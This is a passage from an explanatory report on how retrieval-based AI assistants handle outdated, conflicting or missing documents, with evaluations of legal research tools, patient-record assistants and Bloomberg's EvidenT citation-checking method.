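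Even with the method, Qwen3.5-9B did worse than random choice. A program that picked at random among the files containing an answer would be right a third of the time with five files. With ten files, of which one is correct, two are false and two are old, it would be right a fifth of the time. The scoring may partly explain the model's result. Li and colleagues evaluated a single sentence from each answer and required it to commit to the correct fact. In one published example, a small model began by reporting that the documents disagreed about the date of an incident, and the judge marked the answer wrong.

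DRQA does not separate reported disagreements from false answers, so it penalises a response that Cattan and colleagues would reward when the sources really conflict. Some of the method's gain could come from making models commit to an answer more often, though a user might prefer a reported disagreement to a confident mistake. When a later date settles the matter, both benchmarks expect the current answer.

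### Telling the model which source to trust

A simpler remedy is to add an instruction such as "prefer signed documents" or "trust the project tracker". Sarangdhar (2026), in *Why Your Internal AI Assistant Gives Wrong Answers*, argues that such instructions cannot make up for a messy collection of files. Her main evidence is a study in which an instruction to prefer trusted sources raised their use from 12% to only 21%. She wrote the article for 1up, which sells software for maintaining approved answers and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

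The figures come from *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), a pre-launch evaluation of a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. For this experiment, Gemini 3 Pro searched the open web to answer 287 questions, once with a list of trusted websites in its instructions and once without. The listed sites accounted for 21% of 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of 1,330 without it.

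The experiment used the web rather than a company's internal files. On the web, a model can cite a listed site only if it finds a suitable page there, and for some questions there may be no such page. In a project folder, retrieval may already have given the model both the signed amendment and the draft, so it only has to choose between them. Einarsson and colleagues also measured only whether the model followed the list, and a citation to an unlisted site could still be trustworthy.

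The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Sarangdhar's article: an instruction to prefer certain websites had a limited effect on one model's web searches. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with old and new Wikipedia passages is closer to answering from a document bundle. The models they tested sometimes answered from an outdated passage despite an instruction to prefer current information. But the experiment had no comparison without the instruction, so it does not show how much the instruction helped.

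Writing a rule that works for every record is also difficult. An instruction to trust Notion over other documents would help with the GDP question, where the Notion table was right and the draft report was wrong. But it would lead to the wrong interview count, because that Notion entry was out of date and the revised memo was right.

A developer can instead restrict the assistant's searches to an approved archive. The Icelandic service had a mode that searched only about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the answers in that mode addressed the question, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the archive answers that did not address the question, 87% included a statement that the archive had too little information. Among the answers that did address the question, reviewers rated 89% of those from the archive and 85% of those from the web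 as factually accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The restriction mostly led the assistant to abstain when the archive lacked an answer. It could not keep out outdated information, because the articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and nobody had updated them since. Reviewers flagged an outdated source in 16 of the 262 archive answers they examined.

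## Legal research and litigation files

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its emails, contracts and reports and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers also search published court decisions for rules that support their case. In both searches, they may need to confirm that something does not exist, such as an email about a side agreement or a later decision that overrules the one they want to cite. An assistant that reads only a few retrieved passages cannot confirm this.

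### Assist, a search tool for litigation files

Relativity sells software that law firms use to store and review case documents. Its question-answering tool is called Assist, recently renamed from aiR Assist. According to the company's current guide, *Assist (aiR Assist)*, an administrator first builds an index of up to 300,000 documents, and a workspace can have five such indexes. The user picks one and types a question. A language model decides whether the question is suitable and writes the search queries. Assist then answers by retrieval-augmented generation and links to the documents it cites. A summary lists the searches, so a lawyer can check whether the model used the right search terms, such as a codename.

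The index leaves out documents with no extracted text, such as unconverted scans, and those with more than 5 MB of extracted text. Assist searches in English by default, so a user with German emails has to tell it to search in German. As in Google's notebooks, two users can get different answers because they have access to different files.

Relativity states in its guide that Assist does not search exhaustively or review each document individually. It works best when the key evidence is in a few focused documents and is less accurate when the evidence is scattered or unclear. The guide gives no error rates, but the warning fits the results from the simulated companies.

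The same guide nevertheless suggests questions such as "Did John Maxwell send an email about the compliance policy?" If Assist finds the email, the lawyer can open it to confirm the answer. If it finds nothing, the email may not exist, the search may have ranked it too low, or the index may lack it. A reliable "no" requires checking every document. A keyword search can check all the indexed text for an exact word, but it will miss an email that calls the compliance policy "the new rules". To catch such emails, somebody has to read the documents, or software has to classify each one.

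### Estimating what a search missed

Reading every document is often too expensive, so lawyers estimate how much relevant material a search has missed. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a guide to review software, describes the usual method, called an elusion test. People read a random sample of the documents the software labelled not relevant, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

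If reviewers find r relevant documents in a sample of n, and the discarded pile contains N documents, the estimated number of missed documents is

M = N × r / n.

If the search found F relevant documents, its estimated recall is

F / (F + M).

ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which three of 1,078 documents sampled from those a search left out are relevant. The elusion rate, the share of left-out documents that are relevant, is therefore about 0.28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06% to 0.81%. For 100,000 left-out documents, that range corresponds to between 60 and 810 missed relevant ones. ACEDS puts recall between 83% and 99%, which implies that the search found about 4,000 relevant documents.

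This is good evidence that the search found most of the relevant documents, but it is a poor way to find a single email. A random sample of 1,078 documents from 100,000 has only a 1.1% chance of including that email. To have a 95% chance, the lawyers would have to read 95,000 documents. Even if the sample contained no relevant documents, the pile could still hold as many as about 280, a rate of roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size.

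Courts also pay attention to small elusion rates when many documents have been discarded. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, one party sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. The law firm Sidley reports that the special master handling evidence disputes for the court applied this 0.08% rate to about 660,000 documents. He estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained and concluded that the parties needed to consider more search terms. With only two relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for his estimate would be about 70 to 2,000.

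The test also works for searches without AI. Hunton, another law firm, describes a case in which a court ordered it for a keyword search whose terms both sides had agreed on. Assist does not sort documents into relevant and irrelevant, so lawyers would have to define the discarded pile themselves, for example as every document in the index that the answer does not cite. Reviewers can also make the result look too good. ACEDS warns of bias when they know that every document in the sample has already been rejected.

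### When a later court overrules a decision

Legal research has fewer established checks of this kind. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that e-discovery methods are well studied, but that there are few studies of legal research tools, each covering particular products at one point in time.

In case law, the superseded document is an overruled decision, which a later court has declared is no longer binding precedent. The text stays in the databases, and parts of it may still be good law, so legal publishers mark such decisions. For example, a red flag in Westlaw's KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

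Language models cannot yet replace these marks by reading the decisions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones, and asked which cases each decision had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73% of 236 decisions and GPT-5 for 71%. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases. Others named a case that the court had only mentioned, or one that did not appear in the text.

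The researchers also asked directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 wrongly answered no 55 times, and Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. When asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, both models were right every time. They could apply the rule that only a later decision can overrule an earlier one, but this did not help them find the overruling in a long opinion. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may make fewer errors. Errors may also be less common with recent cases, since GPT-5 did better on decisions since 1954 (82%) than on those before 1882 (35%).

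### What the Stanford study tested

Commercial research tools can use the publishers' databases as well as a language model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three such tools, after LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had advertised that retrieval prevented or nearly eliminated hallucinations. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose them according to the results:

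- 80 general legal questions, some from practice material for the bar exam
- 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or time, including overruled cases
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions based on a mistaken premise

The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without a citation. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly supported, but it did not have to cover the whole question. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

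| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time when it answered from memory rather than a legal database, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI could search only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which helps explain why so many of its answers were incomplete. Its low hallucination rate is misleading because it counts those incomplete answers in the total. When incomplete answers are excluded, the rates are roughly 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Practical Law.

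The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, but not which passages the model had received. Magesh and colleagues inferred the likely causes of the hallucinations from this information. An error could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply, for instance because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
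| The model reasoned badly about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better retrieval would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, because Westlaw's model often had useful documents but misinterpreted them. Several of its answers gave the opposite of what the court had decided, and another presented a statement by the defendant as a ruling.

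Errors involving overruled decisions were sometimes hard to detect from the citation. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches from the California case *Arturo D.* as valid, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. In a trial run excluded from the results, the tool applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that described *Casey* and was still valid, so LexisNexis's checking system marked the citation as positive. A warning attached to *Casey* does not automatically appear on later decisions that discuss it.

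Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out those marked with a red flag. If so, the user saw the outdated rule without the warning.

Lexis+ AI also answered incorrectly that a federal appeals court had not decided what employees must prove in certain disputes over medical leave. It cited the recent, controlling decision alongside older, conflicting rulings by lower courts. The mistake resembles listing every notice period for order 417 when the folder shows which one applies.

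### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research in cases and statutes. The Stanford group replied that the company had denied several requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext (2024) noted that the study had also quoted an executive's claim about hallucinations falling "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that he meant the Westlaw tool, which it had not tested. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

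Thomson Reuters responded in June, as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported. In its reply, the company said that its internal tests had found about 90% accuracy and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely asked. Both results could be right if most customers ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present their figures as an everyday error rate, but they argued that lawyers need research tools most for difficult questions. The company's reply did not include the questions or answers behind its 90% figure, so outsiders could not check it.

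LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that an update released in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. It defended its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" by explaining that users could open and review each linked source. This guarantees only that the source exists, and a real source can still contradict the answer that cites it, as *People v. Lopez* did.

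Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same main figures, based on tests from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises treating the tests with caution because they seem to concern older versions of the products.

### Newer tests of legal research

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis more recently, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contained a certain provision. The questions covered all 50 US states, and the correct answers came from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build.

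| Tool | Correct answers | Existing provisions found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions. It returned a list of states, and a missing state counted as a "no", so a reader could not tell whether that state lacked the law or the search had overlooked it. Westlaw AI found most of the provisions but gave 596 false positives. The figures in the table imply that the correct answer was "no" for about 58% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched Westlaw AI's accuracy. The paper's baseline, however, assumes an even split between yes and no.

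STARA works more like an exhaustive review. It divides the statutes into provisions, adds the definitions and cross-references each one needs, and has a language model classify every provision that passes a broad keyword filter. The comparison with the commercial tools was not entirely even, because Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters and the researchers had to shorten the background information.

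The Department of Labor's survey also had gaps, although a team of attorneys spends more than six months on it. It listed ten states with laws on self-employment assistance, and STARA found five more. After corrections for such gaps, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores could differ from the ones in the table.

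Vals AI's first study comparing legal AI tools with lawyers, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), covered four tools and seven tasks. One task required multi-step research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Lawyers scored 70.1% on it and the only participating tool scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

AI products did better in the second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law. Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT answered them in July, and lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of citations for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74%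 and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 78% and 81%.

The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, so their lower score does not mean that they were wrong more often. Vals AI suggests that they lost points because their short answers left out details that the reference answers included. AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. On the questions where the lawyers scored higher, they led by an average of 9 points.

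Overall scores are also a poor guide to how well a product avoids outdated law. Under the grading rules, an answer that cited amended or superseded law could still receive two of the three points for citations, and losing the third reduced its total score by about 13 out of 100. The reference answers could also go out of date. One listed three states with a certain rule on hospital aid as of March 2025, but Colorado's repeal took effect on 1 July, just before the products answered. ChatGPT correctly named the two remaining states. The specialised legal products found only some of the states or none.

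Average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis, were absent from the study. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and LawNext (2025) reports that another large provider, vLex, chose not to participate. Vendors that expected to do badly may therefore be missing from the results.

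Thomson Reuters has since published results for its newer product, CoCounsel Legal. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that attorneys preferred its response over an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 complex tasks. He works for the company and does not say how many of the other responses were as good as the reference and how many were worse. He also warns that a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous than an invented one.

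Court records show that such errors still reach judges. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake. Afane and colleagues noted that most of the earlier incidents came from general chatbots, not commercial research platforms.

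### Contracts with later amendments

There seems to be no published test of whether an assistant applies an amendment that overrides the main agreement. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* describes incorporating amendments into a master contract as a challenge for language models but reports no measurements.

The closest test, *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), uses contracts with planted contradictions. Some altered clauses conflict with the law, and others conflict with another clause in the same contract so that the parties could not follow both. The model has to recognise the contradiction as a defect. With an amendment, the parties change the terms on purpose, and the assistant has to work out which clause now applies and to what. A model could do well on this test and still report the 30-day and 60-day periods for order 417 as an error in the contract.

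Vendors already offer to answer questions about large collections of contracts. iManage (2026), which supplies document systems to law firms, announced an assistant that searches a firm's whole repository and cites its sources. In one sample request, a user asks for all of a certain author's license agreements and whether any have a New York jurisdiction clause. Answering this, like the earlier question about 40 supplier contracts, requires every file, including any amendment that moved disputes from New York to another state. The announcement does not report how many agreements or amendments the search misses.

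## Patient records

A hospital patient's chart is a set of documents that grows every day. Doctors, nurses, therapists and front-desk staff write separate notes, while laboratory results, X-ray reports and drug orders go into other parts of the record. Outdated text is harder to recognise in a chart than in a folder of contracts, because staff often copy yesterday's text into today's note, which gives it a new date and sometimes a new author.

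### Copied text, old lists and late results

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes written from 2015 to 2020 on almost two million adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as copied if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was copied. The share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the copied text came from a different author.

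The true share of repeated content is probably higher, because the method missed paraphrases. But some text that seemed to come from other authors may have come from shared templates.

Copying helps doctors keep important facts visible, because the software requires a new note for every visit and every day of a hospital stay, and few people have time to read the old ones. Notes with little copied text spread information across many documents. A telephone note contains 42 new words on average, so a reader has to open about a dozen to find 500. The median record had only 4,285 words, which would easily fit in a modern context window, but the longest had 6.6 million.

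Copied text is often wrong by the time somebody signs the note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, examined 173 notes that residents, who are doctors in specialist training, had written in an intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied passages with laboratory values, radiology reports, signed orders and the medication administration record, which lists the drug doses that staff gave. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most (61%) were omissions, such as a current antibiotic missing from the treatment plan. These are some of the others:

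| Text in the note | What the rest of the chart showed |
|---|---|
| "holding quetiapine" | The patient was still receiving the drug |
| "stopping dobutamine", because an oxygen reading had improved | The reading had since fallen, and doctors had restarted the drug |
| "No new imaging", copied from a note two days older | The patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours |

The reviewer did not check the text that residents typed themselves, so the study does not show that copying produces more errors than typing. Notes with a higher share of copied text did contain more statements that were out of date, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

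Charts also have running lists of drugs and diagnoses. Somebody has to remove a drug when the patient stops taking it, or a suspected diagnosis when tests rule it out. Staff can copy these lists into their notes, as *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out. If somebody later corrects the list, the copies don't change.

Some notes become outdated within hours. *From Sentiment to Signal* warns that text available at 16:00 may reflect an assessment made at 09:00. A blood result that arrives at noon can contradict the doctor's interpretation while the note stays the same. An assistant may also assume a result that does not exist yet. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and in one case an AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control".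 The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood sugar test.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR is an assistant inside the hospital's record system that answers questions about one patient's chart. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how staff used it. The developers evaluated their own tool, although the evaluation covers real use.

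Before asking ChatEHR a question, the user chooses a time range and the types of data to include, such as notes, medication orders or laboratory results. The software loads everything that matches into the model's context window instead of retrieving a few passages. If the text doesn't fit, the software splits it, has the model process the parts in parallel, and combines the responses. Shah and colleagues report that ChatEHR can handle records of up to 20 million tokens.

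Letting users select which data types the assistant reads avoids some retrieval failures, but users can leave out evidence by mistake. A doctor who selects only notes will get an answer that ignores the medication orders. Users included all available data types in about a third of sessions. Splitting a long record creates another risk, because an old treatment plan and the order that cancelled it may end up in different parts.

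ChatEHR's instructions tell the model to explain when an answer is missing from the data or may lie outside the chosen period. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the model does so.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Belgian hospital's assistant, which retrieves material from patient data, hospital documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 64% used it daily.

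Stanford began testing ChatEHR with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. On 9 September it opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners). According to the evaluation, 1,075 people completed the training video and there were more than 23,000 sessions in roughly three months. The evaluation describes all 1,075 as routine users, but its counts of physicians, residents, fellows and advanced practice providers who used the tool at least once total only 815. About 100 people used ChatEHR on a given day.

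One user's account shows why doctors want such a tool. Almost 70 laboratory stains had not identified the type of cancer in a lymph node. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford, which led to a specialist review and a definite answer.

### Invented, wrong and missing facts

Shah and colleagues used an automatic checker to count errors in ChatEHR's summaries. The checker cut each summary and the patient's record into pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether they supported the facts in the summary. The researchers counted an unsupported fact as a hallucination if the record contained nothing like it, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it.

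In 719 summaries from September to December 2025, the checker found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, or 2.33 errors in total. Half of the summaries had at most one error, so the other half must have averaged roughly four. If errors had occurred at random with the same mean (a Poisson distribution), only about a third of the summaries would have had one or none. Some requests or charts are therefore probably much harder than others.

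The researchers reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most involved events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misunderstood treatment plans. The evaluation does not report how serious the errors were, although the checker's instructions asked for a rating of possible harm.

These figures apply only to summaries, which made up about 30% of the responses in the sample. Answers to questions such as "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" had no comparable error count. Users could rate any response, but only about 5% did, and a third of their ratings were negative.

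The checker also could not count omissions. The closest evidence comes from another Stanford tool, which drafts summaries of hospital stays for doctors to edit. According to Stanford (2026), each draft included the reason for admission, an overview of the stay and a summary for each diagnosis. *MedAgentBrief* reports a ten-week pilot in which the tool produced 384 drafts for 11 physicians, who gave feedback on 100 of them.

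| Tool | Who looked for errors | Invented facts | Wrong facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR | An automatic checker | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary | Not counted |
| MedAgentBrief | Physicians who received the drafts | In 2% of summaries | In 20% of summaries | In 25% of summaries |

The rates of invented facts differ so much that the counting method probably explains part of the gap. A busy physician can overlook a false detail, and the checker may label a true statement as invented if the supporting passage is not among the 200 pieces it retrieved. The tools also did different jobs, so the table cannot show which one is more accurate.

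Omissions were the most common problem that physicians reported with MedAgentBrief. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found a similar pattern in 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI chart summaries. Their feedback was mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. In one serious hallucination, the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

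The 25% figure may be too low for doctors who use an assistant to learn about an unfamiliar patient. The physicians in the MedAgentBrief pilot were responsible for the patients in question, so they had a better chance of noticing that something was missing.

Similar tools are now reaching many more hospitals. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports that ChatGPT can answer questions using charts in Epic, a widely used record system. In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians gave 4,363 ratings and rated 99.1% of responses safe and 93% good or better for accuracy. The article does not report whether the physicians compared each response with the full chart, which they would need to do to find omissions.

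### Checking statements against the chart

Stanford adapted its error checker from a system described by Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*. The original works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into statements, which can be whole sentences or single claims.
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores each fact with the time and type of note.
3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the experiments.
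4. A language model judges whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it, or do not address it.

For example, one AI summary contained the statement "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The notes showed that doctors had inserted the breathing tube for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

The researchers tested the system on 13,290 statements about 100 intensive care patients. Some came from summaries written by clinicians and the rest from summaries written by a language model. Three clinicians judged each statement, and other physicians helped settle disagreements. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that speed, a doctor would need over an hour to check a 30-statement summary.

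These are the results for the AI-written summaries:

| Unit of text | Agreement between individual clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

For single claims, VeriFact's score is almost the same as the clinicians'. The abstract suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single claims. HLTH (2026) reports 93.2% agreement for VeriFact and compares it with the same 88.5%.

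The comparison also favours VeriFact because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's judgements. Suppose there are only two possible labels, each clinician is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 88.5% between clinicians on single claims implies that each is about 94% accurate, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the estimate for clinicians is about 92%, close to VeriFact's 92.7%. If clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower than these estimates. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that VeriFact is roughly as good as a clinician at this task, but not that it is better.

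Most statements in the AI-written summaries were true, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a checker finds the false ones. Clinicians often disagreed about which statements were false. Among individual claims that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement between clinicians was only 34%.

VeriFact checks the statements in a text, so it cannot detect missing facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* presents a different method, in which several language models check whether a summary contains particular facts. Someone must first decide which facts a good summary should contain.

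VeriFact also treats everything in the chart as true. Chung and colleagues warn that an error can remain in older notes after a doctor has corrected it, and the system may retrieve the old note as evidence. Sorting the facts by date worked no better than sorting them by relevance, so the researchers suspected that the judging model made little use of dates. Stanford's version uses a newer model and found mistakes in the order of events, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

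### A stopped drug that stays in the notes

The following case is constructed, although Grattan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a note included a plan to continue heparin after the medication record showed that it had stopped. A patient with an irregular heartbeat takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. Her chart contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
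|---|---|
| 2 March | The admission note includes the plan "continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily" |
| 4 March, 08:00 | A nurse records a dose of apixaban |
| 4 March, 15:00 | The patient has a stomach bleed, and a doctor enters an order to stop apixaban |
| 5, 6 and 7 March | Each daily note repeats the plan from 2 March, which residents have copied forward |

On 8 March, a doctor who has just taken over a patient's care asks an assistant which blood thinner the patient is taking. It replies, "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, according to the progress note of 7 March." The note contains those words, but the patient has just had a serious bleed, and if the doctor relies on the answer, she may prescribe apixaban again.

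Preferring the newest document would not help, because the copied note was written three days after the order to stop the drug. In a tool like ChatEHR, the doctor could also exclude the order by selecting only notes. If she selected every data type from 5 March onwards, the assistant would receive all three outdated notes but not the order. With the whole chart, the model would have the evidence to answer correctly, but it would still have to recognise that one order outweighs several matching notes.

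An automatic checker could make the same mistake. If it searched for facts similar to "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily", the copied plans would probably rank highest, and the judging model could mark the statement as supported. VeriFact's experiment used only clinical notes as evidence, so it would have missed a stop order recorded elsewhere in the chart.

The cited note supports the wrong answer, so the doctor wouldn't notice the error by opening it. She has to check the medication administration record, which shows the last dose at 08:00 on 4 March, and the order that stopped apixaban that afternoon. She also needs to read the staff's notes about the bleed to find out whether they meant to restart the drug later.

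The sentence about apixaban has exactly the same wording in the notes of 2 March and 7 March, which suggests that it was copied. Epic can highlight copied text, a feature that Grattan and colleagues used in their review. The doctor could see from the highlighting that the 7 March sentence was copied, but she would still need the medication record to find out whether it was true.

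## What human reviewers catch when answers carry citations

Bloomberg, the financial data company, gave 55 employees an AI assistant for a month, and they often had trouble with its citations. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot and the changes that followed. The employees worked in areas such as support, legal and compliance, and asked about 4,000 questions during their normal work. The assistant retrieved documents from internal wikis, policy manuals and product documentation, and used a language model to write answers with numbered citations.

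Users liked the fluent answers but ran into three problems:

- Some citations led to plausible web addresses that were not among the retrieved documents.
- Others led to a real document that did not contain the text behind the claim, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift.
- Even when the document was right, users had difficulty finding the supporting passage in a long text.

Kabra and colleagues do not report how often each problem occurred.

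### A program that checks the quotations

Their solution, also called EvidenT, adds a check before the model writes its answer:

1. A language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records the address of each source.
2. A program compares each passage with the document at that address.
3. The language model writes an answer using only the passages that passed the check.
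4. When the user clicks a citation, the interface highlights the passage in the original.

The program splits each passage into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates

overlap = sequences also found in the document / all sequences in the passage.

The system keeps a passage that scores above 0.7 and trims a lower-scoring one to the part that matches. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents, then corrects the address or discards the passage. This correction matters because the larger of the two models tested gave the wrong address for 13.5% of passages.

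The invented 12-word clause "The buyer may end a framework order on sixty days' written notice" has eight five-word sequences. If the model copied "ninety" instead of "sixty", four of them would no longer match, and the program would cut the passage after "on", removing the wrong number. In a 40-word passage, however, one wrong word affects at most five of 36 sequences, so the overlap would be at least 0.86 and the passage would pass with the wrong number in it.

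Kabra and colleagues tested the method on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two Llama models. They compared it with an ordinary citation prompt and with a prompt for a citation after every sentence.

| Share of answers | Ordinary prompt | Citation after every sentence | EvidenT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing a document that experts had chosen, smaller model | 52% | 47% | 77% |
| Citing a document that experts had chosen, larger model | 73% | 71% | 93% |
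| Citing an address that was not retrieved, smaller model | 31% | 54% | 0% |
| Citing an address that was not retrieved, larger model | 18% | 23% | 0% |

The abstract gives an average gain of 29%, which matches the larger model's relative improvement. The test did not include the assistant that employees had used in the pilot, so it does not show how much better EvidenT is than that system. Bloomberg later ran EvidenT for five months with more than 200 employees. Their helpfulness ratings were 28% higher in relative terms than those for the earlier kind of system, although Kabra and colleagues caution that other factors may have contributed. All these figures come from the company's evaluation of its own tool.

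An answer passed if it cited at least one document that experts had chosen. If the experts had listed the amendment, Schedule B and the order form for order 417, an answer that cited only the amendment would have passed. The program also compares passages only with retrieved documents, so it cannot detect a missing document. It would give an exact copy of a superseded clause a perfect score of 1.

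### What opening a citation can show

Reviewers can catch errors by opening a citation and checking whether the passage supports the claim. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found errors in answers from Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools by reading the cited cases, which did not say what the answers claimed.

Even if the cited passage supports the claim, a later file may have replaced it, or the search may have missed other files. To check, the reviewer needs information from outside the answer, such as a list of all the files and a record of which are signed.

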